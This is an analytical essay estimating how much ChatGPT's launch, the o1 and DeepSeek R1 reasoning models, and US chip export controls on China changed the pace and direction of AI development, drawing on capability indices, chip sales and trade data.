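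Other laboratories had comparable models and kept them private. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI, a group that measures trends in AI, combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-3.5 has 118.6 points and Google's PaLM, from April 2022, has 114.6. The margins of error overlap so much that PaLM may have been the better model. Of the seven highest-scoring models from before ChatGPT, Epoch AI lists five as unreleased. These are PaLM and four others from Google, its sister company DeepMind, and a partnership of Microsoft and Nvidia. Outsiders could use only the other two, both from OpenAI.

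Several companies had also built chatbots. Google announced one called LaMDA in May 2021 but let few people try it. Meta released BlenderBot, which flopped, and then Galactica, which it soon withdrew, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. Character.AI, a company founded by former Google engineers, opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Anthropic says in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid starting a race to build more powerful systems, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*.

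### How soon would a substitute have come?

OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic's Amodei had kept Claude private to avoid a race, but Inside Retail reports that rumours about the project prompted Sam Altman to act in mid-November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT by the end of that month, apparently sooner than it otherwise would have.

If OpenAI had kept to its earlier plan, the public would have waited 104 days longer. The plan might have slipped, of course. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance of a launch in March and that otherwise the wait would have been a year. The average delay would then be

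0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.2 months.

The probabilities are guesses, but the plan and the nearly finished product make a delay of three to six months the most likely answer.

Anthropic's release of Claude in March 2023 is only limited evidence that a similar chatbot would have appeared without ChatGPT. Anthropic explained that it began to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed, and ChatGPT had helped to narrow it. Microsoft's chatbot is better evidence because it depended less on ChatGPT's release. Microsoft had been working with GPT-4 since the summer of 2022 and added a chatbot based on it to its Bing search engine in February 2023, though ChatGPT's success may have hurried that launch too.

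If OpenAI had never had a chat project, rather than just skipping the November 2022 launch, the wait for a similar chatbot would be much harder to estimate. Google had the staff and the models but feared for its reputation, and Anthropic was deliberately holding back. A wait of six to eighteen months seems plausible, since a small company with less to lose could have released one first.

Nobody can say with confidence, also, how the public would have received a different product in March, since even OpenAI's employees underestimated the demand for ChatGPT. Willison (2023) quotes a report that they bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. GPT-4 was a better model, but OpenAI charged $20 a month for access to it, and a paid assistant would have spread more slowly than a free one.

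### What did companies and researchers do next?

Google changed the most. Its managers reportedly declared a "code red" in December 2022. The company announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April. Google had already been able to release a chatbot for over a year, so its sudden hurry is good evidence that a competitor's success changed its plans.

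The evidence about Microsoft is weaker. Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI in January 2023, reportedly worth $10 billion, but the two companies had been discussing more funding since at least October 2022. Laboratories were also competing before ChatGPT. The Barrington Hills Observer's *The Race to Dominate A.I* (2023) describes how disputes among AI's founders led them to set up rival companies that pushed one another to move faster.

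Newspapers and websites published much more about AI after ChatGPT launched. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) counted an average of 132 articles a month in the six months before the launch and 842 a month afterwards. Researchers had turned to language models earlier. *A Bibliometric Review of Large Language Models Research from 2017 to 2023* (2023) dates the paradigm shift in language research to 2018, when Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT model appeared. The study by Klinger and colleagues, which found that AI research had stopped becoming more varied, also came out before ChatGPT.

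Some studies try to isolate ChatGPT's effect with difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a group that the launch affected and subtracts the change in a similar group that it affected less. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) used this method and found that collaboration on language models became more varied in computer science and social science and less varied in economics. Most other fields showed no consistent effect. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) reviews a comparison in which posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell relative to posts on a mathematics question-and-answer site, where ChatGPT was less useful.

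These comparisons are better than counting papers before and after a date. *Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI* (2025) warns that changes after the launch may be part of longer trends, such as a three-decade shift of AI research towards Asia. But even a perfect comparison of this kind estimates the effect of having a good chatbot instead of none. We want to know the effect of having one in November instead of March, or from OpenAI instead of Google, and the comparison can't measure that because both groups lived through the same launch.

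### Did ChatGPT make AI advance faster?

Chip sales show the clearest break. Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres stayed between $3.6 billion and $3.8 billion throughout 2022, then rose to $4.3 billion in the quarter to April 2023 and $10.3 billion in the next. Drago attributes the investment boom to OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT. The dates fit that explanation, but they also fit GPT-4, which came out a few months before the jump. If GPT-4 would have caused the same rush of orders by itself, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by at most a few months.

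The change appeared later in capital spending. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022, slightly less in 2023 and nearly $230 billion in 2024. Amazon was cutting back on warehouses in 2023, so that year's total understates the growth in AI spending.

Training compute shows no obvious break. Anthropic recalls that the computing used for the largest models was growing tenfold a year in the mid-2010s. The average since 2010 has been closer to fourfold, and growth did not clearly speed up after 2022. A small effect is still possible, because four months of progress at the fourfold rate increases compute by a factor of only about 1.6, and individual models differ by much more than that.

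An unchanged trend also doesn't prove that ChatGPT had no effect, because the trend might have slowed without it. Each further increase in computing costs more than the last. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites an estimate that the computing for GPT-4 cost $79 million. Amodei told Perrigo that the leading models of 2024 would cost around $1 billion each to train, and that on trend the next generation would cost $10 billion. A company can spend $79 million on a promising experiment, but it probably needs customers to justify spending $10 billion. ChatGPT may have sped up AI most by persuading investors that these customers existed, although GPT-4 or Bing could have persuaded them soon afterwards.

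Capability began to rise faster about sixteen months after ChatGPT's release. In Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rises by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. The evidence points more strongly to a change of method than to investment prompted by ChatGPT, which should have made more money and computing the main source of the 2024 models' gains. The delay itself is consistent with an effect of ChatGPT, since investors needed time to react, Nvidia needed time to make the chips, and developers needed time to train models on them.

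*Reasoning models* write out a long series of steps before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final answer to a mathematics problem or programming task is right. OpenAI released the first prominent ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the apparent break. A contributor to *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notices a similar mismatch in data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The faster trend in that data seems to begin in February or March 2024, and it includes several models that don't reason in this way.

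The mismatch may come largely from how people fit the lines. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. On its release, o1-mini scored about 4 points more than the best non-reasoning model of that month. Let *t* be the number of years since September 2024 and *a* the best non-reasoning score at that time. The two trends are then

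*a* + 6*t* for other models and *a* + 4 + 14*t* for reasoning models.

These lines cross at *t* = −0.5, which is March 2024. Fitting two straight lines that have to meet will therefore tend to place the bend some months too early, because joined lines cannot show a sudden jump.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) supports this reading. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results left out of the fitting. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three measures. The fourth, a set of programming problems in which a model has five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that showed acceleration concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

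Non-reasoning models also improved quickly in 2024, gaining nearly 8 points between February and October. But nobody had clearly beaten GPT-4 for almost a year before that, and rivals were partly catching up. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11.4 points, or just under 6 a year.

Epoch AI calls its scores for models from before 2023 highly uncertain, and any comparison of the trends before and after ChatGPT depends on those scores. The essay *General capability* adds that the size of a point depends on the index's assumptions, so a step from 120 to 130 need not be the same improvement as a step from 140 to 150. On balance, reasoning models explain the acceleration much better than a delayed effect of ChatGPT does, though money that ChatGPT attracted may have helped pay for them.

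Without ChatGPT, the public would probably have started using capable chatbots three to six months later. There is no good evidence that ChatGPT permanently changed how fast AI capabilities improve, but it may have helped sustain a pace that was becoming expensive.

ChatGPT's release had more effect on which company owns the leading product than on the form that product took. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* credits it with making the chatbot the main way people use language models, but the chatbot would probably have won anyway, since Google, Meta, Anthropic and Character.AI had all chosen that form beforehand. Nearly four years after the release, OpenAI still had the largest base of consumer subscribers, according to Taboga, and Perrigo thinks that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. If Amodei had released Claude in the summer of 2022,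 the two companies' positions might have been reversed.

ChatGPT may also have ended companies' habit of announcing strong models without releasing them. Nearly all the leading models that Epoch AI lists from 2023 onwards are available to customers. The list exaggerates the change, because nobody can publish scores for a model kept entirely secret. A successful launch by anyone else would also have put the same pressure on Google.

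### Did reasoning models depend on OpenAI?

OpenAI did not publish the method it used to train o1, and it hid most of the model's reasoning from users. Competitors still produced similar systems within months. The scores below come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Release | Days after o1-preview | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 135.8 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 96 | 142.7 |
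| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 139.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 21 January 2025 | 131 | 136.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 141.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 March 2025 | 200 | 144.6 |

DeepSeek had shown a preview of its model in November 2024, ten weeks after the release of o1-preview, and the Chinese company Alibaba followed about a week later. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that rivals needed about a year to overtake GPT-4 but just over three months to overtake o1.

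The fast followers are not a case of multiple discovery because, unlike Hall and Héroult, they were not working independently. All these companies knew that o1 existed and that its approach worked. Their work before September 2024 is a better test of whether they were reaching the same idea on their own. Google researchers had shown in January 2022 that language models answer better if they write out intermediate steps. In February 2024, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning method that it later used for R1. That July, DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which used reinforcement learning to prove mathematical theorems at the level of a silver medallist in an international competition. In August, researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, studied how to improve answers by spending more computing on each one. Even this work wasn't fully independent, because the press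 had reported rumours about a reasoning project at OpenAI in November 2023.

Several groups therefore discovered the parts of the method independently, and OpenAI was the first to combine them in a product. Taboga cites a peer-reviewed estimate that the reinforcement-learning stage of R1 used only about $294,000 worth of computing, on top of an existing model, which suggests that many others could have tried. Without o1, another laboratory would probably have released something similar within six months to a year.

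When a faster method arrives late, progress falls behind by less than the length of the delay, because the older method keeps improving in the meantime. If reasoning models had arrived later, scores would have risen by 6 points a year during the delay instead of 14, so every later score would be 8 points lower for each year of delay. A six-month delay would lower later scores by 4 points, which reasoning models gain in about three and a half months.

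This calculation assumes that the faster pace lasts. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* links that pace to rapid growth in the computing used for reinforcement learning. It predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending and can no longer grow so fast. Epoch AI's scores had shown no slowdown by June 2026. The best score had risen 12.5 points in the ten months since GPT-5, or about 15 points a year.

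o1 brought forward by less than a year the arrival of AI systems that reason at length before answering. The method behind it sped up progress on tasks with checkable answers, but that method didn't depend on OpenAI. It would also be hard to point to a lasting change of direction, since Google and DeepSeek were already working towards the same kind of system.

### R1 and the demand for chips

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent. The company lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in stock market history, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

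Investors were reacting mainly to a claim about costs. Taboga reports that DeepSeek put the cost of training the underlying model at $5.6 million, while outside estimates for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were $192 million and $170 million. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that R1 produced, and OpenAI charged $60 for its nearest equivalent. If good AI needed so little computing, customers might not need all the chips that Nvidia expected to sell.

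The comparison favoured DeepSeek because its $5.6 million figure left out earlier research and failed experiments, and other analysts doubted the figure. DeepSeek had already published it in December 2024 with V3, the model it used to make R1. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) notes that public attention peaked on 27 January, when DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app chart. The fall in Nvidia's shares may have depended as much on that sudden attention as on the release.

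The forecast of lower demand was wrong. In early February 2025, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion on capital projects that year, up from $52.5 billion in 2024, and Amazon said it would spend about $100 billion, up from $83 billion. Nvidia's share price had recovered by June. Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

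Cheaper AI can increase demand for chips if its use grows enough. If each answer needs a tenth of the computing, total computing rises only if people ask for more than ten times as many answers. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.49 trillion a year later (14 times as much) and 58 trillion in July 2026 (109 times as much). Taboga calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal.

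OpenRouter is a small and fast-growing part of the market, so its figures overstate the growth of AI use overall. Reasoning models also produce far more tokens per task, which would have raised demand even without R1. The sales figures refute the forecast that R1 would shrink demand, but they don't show that R1 increased it, because Nvidia's customers were already planning large increases before January 2025.

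For a rough comparison, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Nvidia's shares fell by only 4.6 per cent over the days Taboga examined, while those of the rival Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35 and 17 per cent. Investors may have learned from 2025 that a strong Chinese model need not hurt chip sales. But they also had less reason to worry about chips this time, because Moonshot did not claim that K3 was cheap to train, and its prices were about half of OpenAI's, whereas R1's had been less than a twentieth. Taboga warns that neither set of share-price changes is an estimate of a release's effect, because company results and, in 2026, a war were also moving the markets.

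For total spending on AI chips, then, R1 caused at most a brief detour, and that was in share prices more than in purchases.

### Open weights and published methods

R1 might have had more lasting effects because DeepSeek published its weights and described its training. *Punctuated Equilibria* treats the release as a sudden turning point that forced a comparison with closed Western models. R1 scored 139.7 points, only 3 fewer than o1, which was a month older.

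Open-weight models had been improving for two years before DeepSeek released R1. Meta had been publishing its Llama models since 2023, and in September 2024 Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored about the same as Meta's best model, Llama 3.1-405B. DeepSeek's V3 beat both in December. The lead in open-weight AI was therefore already passing from the United States to China before R1.

Taboga lists new open-weight models from OpenAI, Google and Nvidia among the developments that followed R1. Only OpenAI's looks like a change of policy. Epoch AI's table includes open models in Google's Gemma series from February 2024, and Nvidia had begun its Nemotron series by then. OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. On 31 January 2025, Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and the company released two open-weight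 models that August. The timing makes R1 a likely cause, though OpenAI kept its best models closed.

Some other supposed reactions were already under way. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out on 31 January, as a response to R1. But when OpenAI announced o3-mini on 20 December, it said it expected to release the model around the end of January.

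Most of the shift away from closed American models on OpenRouter came more than a year after R1's release. Closed models from the four leading American laboratories handled 64 per cent of the platform's traffic in the week of the release, 62 per cent a year later and 23 per cent by July 2026. Even with that smaller share, they were handling nearly forty times as many tokens as at the start. If R1 alone had redirected these customers, most of the drop should have come in the first year. The drop came after many more Chinese releases, so the steady supply of new models was probably more important than R1.

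DeepSeek's training method spread quickly because it was simple to copy. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program marks each one right (1) or wrong (0), and training makes the model more likely to give answers that score above the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. DeepSeek divides these differences by the standard deviation of the marks, here 0.43, which gives each right answer a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The developer does not need a second large model to judge the answers. Within days, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect on a small number puzzle for about $30.

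Other teams would have published similar methods without R1. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, had described reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers in November 2024 and released its models and code. Moonshot AI published an account of its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. Neither release included the weights of a reasoning model as strong as R1. Other developers could study R1's weights and use the model to train smaller ones. R1 probably gave outsiders the method a few weeks or months earlier than they would otherwise have had it. Without R1, comparable open weights might not have appeared until April 2025, when Alibaba released Qwen3, which had almost exactly the same score as R1. Alibaba may itself have learned from R1.

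R1's own independence is disputed. On 29 January 2025, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have improperly trained its model on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation. Taboga explains why copying answers has limits. If an imitator has a small chance *ε* of departing from its teacher's path at each step, its chance of departing at least once in *T* steps is

1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*.

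If a model trained by distillation, which means imitating another model's outputs, has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, it has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one error in 100 steps. It also has no practice recovering from its own mistakes, which reinforcement learning would provide. Since OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning, distillation alone is unlikely to explain R1, but it could have improved DeepSeek's starting model and so shortened the work.

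R1 let anyone download a strong reasoning model perhaps three to six months earlier than they otherwise could have. It probably sped up research at universities and small companies for a time, since they could work on reasoning without first discovering a method. The best evidence that R1 changed AI's direction is limited to one company, OpenAI, which returned to publishing model weights after more than five years and might not have done so in 2025 without a Chinese competitor whose model was free.

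## Have chip export controls and changes of law redirected AI?

DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia made only because of a change in American law. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring a licence for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Some people think these controls have delayed Chinese AI, while others think they have redirected it towards more efficient models, Chinese chips and open weights.

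OpenAI launched ChatGPT 54 days later, so Chinese companies lost access to the best chips just before they most wanted them. The timing was chance in Cournot's sense, because the officials drafting the rule and the engineers preparing the chatbot were not responding to one another. The controls themselves were less accidental. The United States had already restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, and its rivalry with China would probably have led to similar controls within a year or two if BIS had not acted in October 2022.

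### What the United States restricted

The original rule applied to chips that reached two limits. The first was a computing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips, exactly the A100's rate.

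Nvidia cut the rate at which the A100 exchanges data with other chips to 400 gigabytes a second, renamed the chip the A800 and sold it to China legally. It did the same with its newer H100, which became the H800. For another year, Chinese companies could buy chips that calculated as fast as the ones Americans used. The rule also restricted the machines that China needs to manufacture advanced chips. The restrictions on machines have generally tightened since, while those on chips have been both tightened and loosened.

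| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires a licence for the A100 and H100 |
| October 2023 | BIS drops the exchange-rate limit, which brings in the A800 and H800; Nvidia designs the weaker H20 for China |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20 |
| July 2025 | The United States allows H20 sales again, and China then restricts imports |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case |
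| November 2026 | BIS requires a licence to supply overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies |

The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, which opposed the sales. BIS attached conditions, such as limiting shipments to China to half the quantity sold to American customers, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* explains.

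US approval to sell chips to Chinese companies did not ensure delivery. The US government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for these companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, but Beijing withheld approval for large imports. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, and that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

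Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, for the quarter ending on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping these chips but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. If all the chips sold that quarter were H200s at $30,000 each, Nvidia sold 80,000 of them. At that price the stock of chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the reported sales unless Nvidia sold most of those chips earlier. The Hong Kong figure came from two unnamed people.

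Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries. A bill to restrict this had passed the House of Representatives, after an earlier version stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), but BIS (2026) acted without waiting for Congress. Its rule applies when a Chinese company has access to more than 12 million units of computing speed, measured as in the 2022 rule, in one data centre or a linked group, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). About 760 H100s would reach that threshold.

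DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train. On 760 H100s, that would take about 3,700 hours, or five months, so a Chinese company could still train a model like V3 without exceeding the limit. But the chip-hour figure leaves out experiments, and the best models of 2026 need far more computing.

### Have the controls delayed Chinese AI?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants stricter controls, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing for training AI as China. It puts the lag of the best Chinese models at about 6.5 months, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. We can check roughly whether the two numbers fit. If training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods are worth another factor of three, the combined growth is twelvefold a year. A 16-fold gap is then worth

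log 16 / log 12 = 1.1 years,

or about 13 months. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports that the think tank's own analysis also gives 13 months, and that it attributes the shorter actual lag to distillation of American models.

Only part of the 16-fold gap is due to the controls, because American companies also have more money. Heffernan cites a projection that the largest American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, and China's about $102 billion, a ratio of 7.5. If computing were proportional to spending, the controls would account for the remaining factor of about two, or nearly four months by the same calculation. That estimate may be too low, since Chinese companies would probably spend more if they could buy better chips.

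Chinese models were also behind before the controls. In April 2021, ten months after GPT-3, Huawei published PanGu-α, a language model of about the same size but trained on much less text. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. So there is little sign that the gap widened after the controls took effect, although it might have closed without them.

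The best evidence of a delay comes from DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In the technical report for V3.2, published in December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because the company had trained it with less computing power.

Estimates of the gap need care. On Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the best American model scored 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464. Heffernan gives this as a gap of 2.7 per cent, but the scores are not percentages of anything. A lead of 39 points means that people should prefer the American model with probability

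1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56.

That is a small advantage in ordinary conversation, and we can infer little from it about harder tasks. A joint American and British assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the newest American models at cyber tasks.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is different from China's lag behind the United States, though the two are easy to confuse because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed. If an American company published a better open-weight model, the first gap would shrink even if Chinese developers had made no progress. And ByteDance, which made the top Chinese model on Arena that March, keeps its best models closed. Release dates can also mislead, since a developer that holds back a finished model looks less advanced than it is.

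#### Smuggled and rented chips

The delay would probably be longer if the controls had worked as intended. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing. The 90 per cent confidence range, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. A detection rate of 10 per cent would imply eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 per cent.

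Trade figures give some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some buyers do little to hide their purchases. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a contract for four A100s at a Chinese state-owned institute.

The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips supply about 22 per cent of China's AI computing in 2026 and chips rented abroad about 24 per cent, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Without these two sources, Chinese developers would have had about 54 per cent as much computing. By the earlier arithmetic, that would have delayed them by another three months.

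ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* expects the November rule alone to have a larger effect, as its title indicates. It estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's total but a third of those that can train the most advanced models. By the crude calculation used here, losing that third at once would set China back only about two months. However, the Institute for Progress had expected China's rented computing to rise from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, so the delay could grow.

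ChinaTalk stresses that the outcome depends on enforcement. Companies that already rent chips to Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence or stop. According to Mint, the United States had only eight export-control officers stationed abroad in 2025 and plans to have 20 by the end of 2026. Some data-centre owners may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China than to look for new customers. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), on a German investors' site, relays a report that several Chinese laboratories are lengthening their release cycles from six months to a year or more. That would be the clearest sign of a delay yet, but the report is second-hand and it is too early to measure the effect.

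### Did the controls change how DeepSeek builds models?

DeepSeek described how it engineered V3 in a December 2024 technical report and in a 2025 paper on the hardware lessons it learned. V3 is a *mixture of experts*, a network divided into many parts, called experts, only a few of which process each token. It has 671 billion connection weights but uses only 37 billion for each token.

Each expert layer in V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts. The experts are spread over chips in eight servers, so the token's data has to move between chips. DeepSeek reports that data moves at about 160 gigabytes a second between H800s in the same server and about 50 between servers. If a token's eight experts were all in different servers, its data would have to reach all eight over the slower links. DeepSeek limited each token to at most four servers, which halves the traffic on the slower links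 in the worst case, and used the faster links to pass the data on within each server.

The H800's links to other chips were still slow enough to cause problems. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 per cent, for managing communication. It also avoided a common way of splitting a layer's calculations across several chips during training, because it would have required the chips to exchange too much data.

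These details can be traced to one clause of the 2022 rule. If BIS had limited only computing speed, as it did a year later, Nvidia would have sold China chips like the H20, which calculates slowly but communicates quickly. DeepSeek's engineers would have faced a different problem and probably chosen a different design.

Efficiency as a general aim was much older. Google researchers published large mixture-of-experts models in 2020 and 2021. Alibaba reported in 2021 that it had trained one with 10 trillion connection weights on 512 chips in ten days. That year, before any ban on Nvidia's A100 chip, DeepSeek's parent company built a cluster of 10,000 A100s. It chose a cheaper version of the chip, and DeepSeek later wrote that the cluster came close to the performance of Nvidia's standard system at half the cost.

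Other savings in DeepSeek's models would be useful on any chip. When a language model writes an answer, it stores information about earlier tokens to avoid recalculating it. DeepSeek's V2, from May 2024, needed 93 per cent less memory for this than the company's previous large model. A developer with plenty of H100s would also want that saving, to serve more customers with the same chips.

Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption came both from limited computing and capital and from Beijing's own priorities. That seems right. The controls changed how DeepSeek arranged its calculations, much as the hardware lottery would predict, though V3 is still a transformer. They probably also made DeepSeek work harder on efficiency, but there is little evidence that they created its interest in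 it.

### Did the controls create a rival chip industry?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. He had a commercial interest in this argument, but it is reasonable, because a company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from someone else. President Trump made the same point in November 2026, though he said he wanted only older chips to go to China. "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," he said, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

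China had started building up its own chip industry long before the October 2022 export controls. Its government set up a national fund for the industry in 2014. Huawei launched its Ascend 910 AI chip in 2019 and its AI programming software, MindSpore, soon afterwards. By April 2021, eighteen months before the controls, it had trained a large language model, PanGu-α, on 2,048 of those chips. However, a factory in Taiwan had made the chips, and Huawei was already under American restrictions.

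The controls increased demand for Chinese chips while making them harder to manufacture. In June 2026 David Feith, a former American official who supports the controls, cited estimates that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, about 1 to 2 per cent of the 6.89 million for the United States. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, according to ServerNews, and considers a shortage of advanced memory chips the main obstacle. The rival supply chain is still small by either estimate, but it may not stay that way, since Huawei has brought forward its next training chip by nine months, to early 2027.

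The 2025 and 2026 reopenings partly tested whether Chinese companies had become locked in to domestic chips. They had not, since they were eager to buy Nvidia's again. CNA reports that in October 2026 a server with eight H200s was offered in mainland China for over 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card that they could import legally.

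Beijing kept the change going by limiting imports. Officials reportedly wanted companies to use Chinese chips to run models and a limited number of Nvidia H200s to train them. That division matches what the Chinese chips can do. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and had to go back to Nvidia's, the *Financial Times* reported in August 2025. Switching chips is easier for running a finished model, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro can now run on several Huawei chips, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* in Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese state.

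Washington's reversals may have strengthened Beijing's case for domestic chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) criticises the mixed signals about what the United States was trying to achieve. American policy on Nvidia's chips changed three times between April 2025 and January 2026, and a Chinese company has to consider that when it plans a data centre that will last for years. It therefore has a reason to support a domestic supplier even while imports are legal. As a result, the controls could have a lasting effect on Chinese chipmaking even if a later president removed them all.

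### Did the controls lead China to publish its models?

A Chinese developer that lacks chips cannot easily serve customers worldwide, but it can publish its weights and let others run the model. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American leadership in chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread. Export controls limit the chips that reach Chinese companies, but they do not stop a data centre in Texas from running DeepSeek's models for American customers.

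This is a plausible motive, but open release has other explanations. A group at Tsinghua University published the weights of GLM-130B, a large language model, in August 2022, two months before the controls. China's 2021 five-year plan had already promoted open-source software. Liang described open release as more cultural than commercial and thought it helped DeepSeek attract talented staff. Meta published its Llama models although it could buy as many chips as it could afford. The controls may have given Chinese companies another reason to keep releasing models openly, but there is no good evidence that the companies would have kept their models closed without the controls.

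### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, is a different kind of test from chip export controls because it restricts how companies sell and use AI. It has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, and for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.

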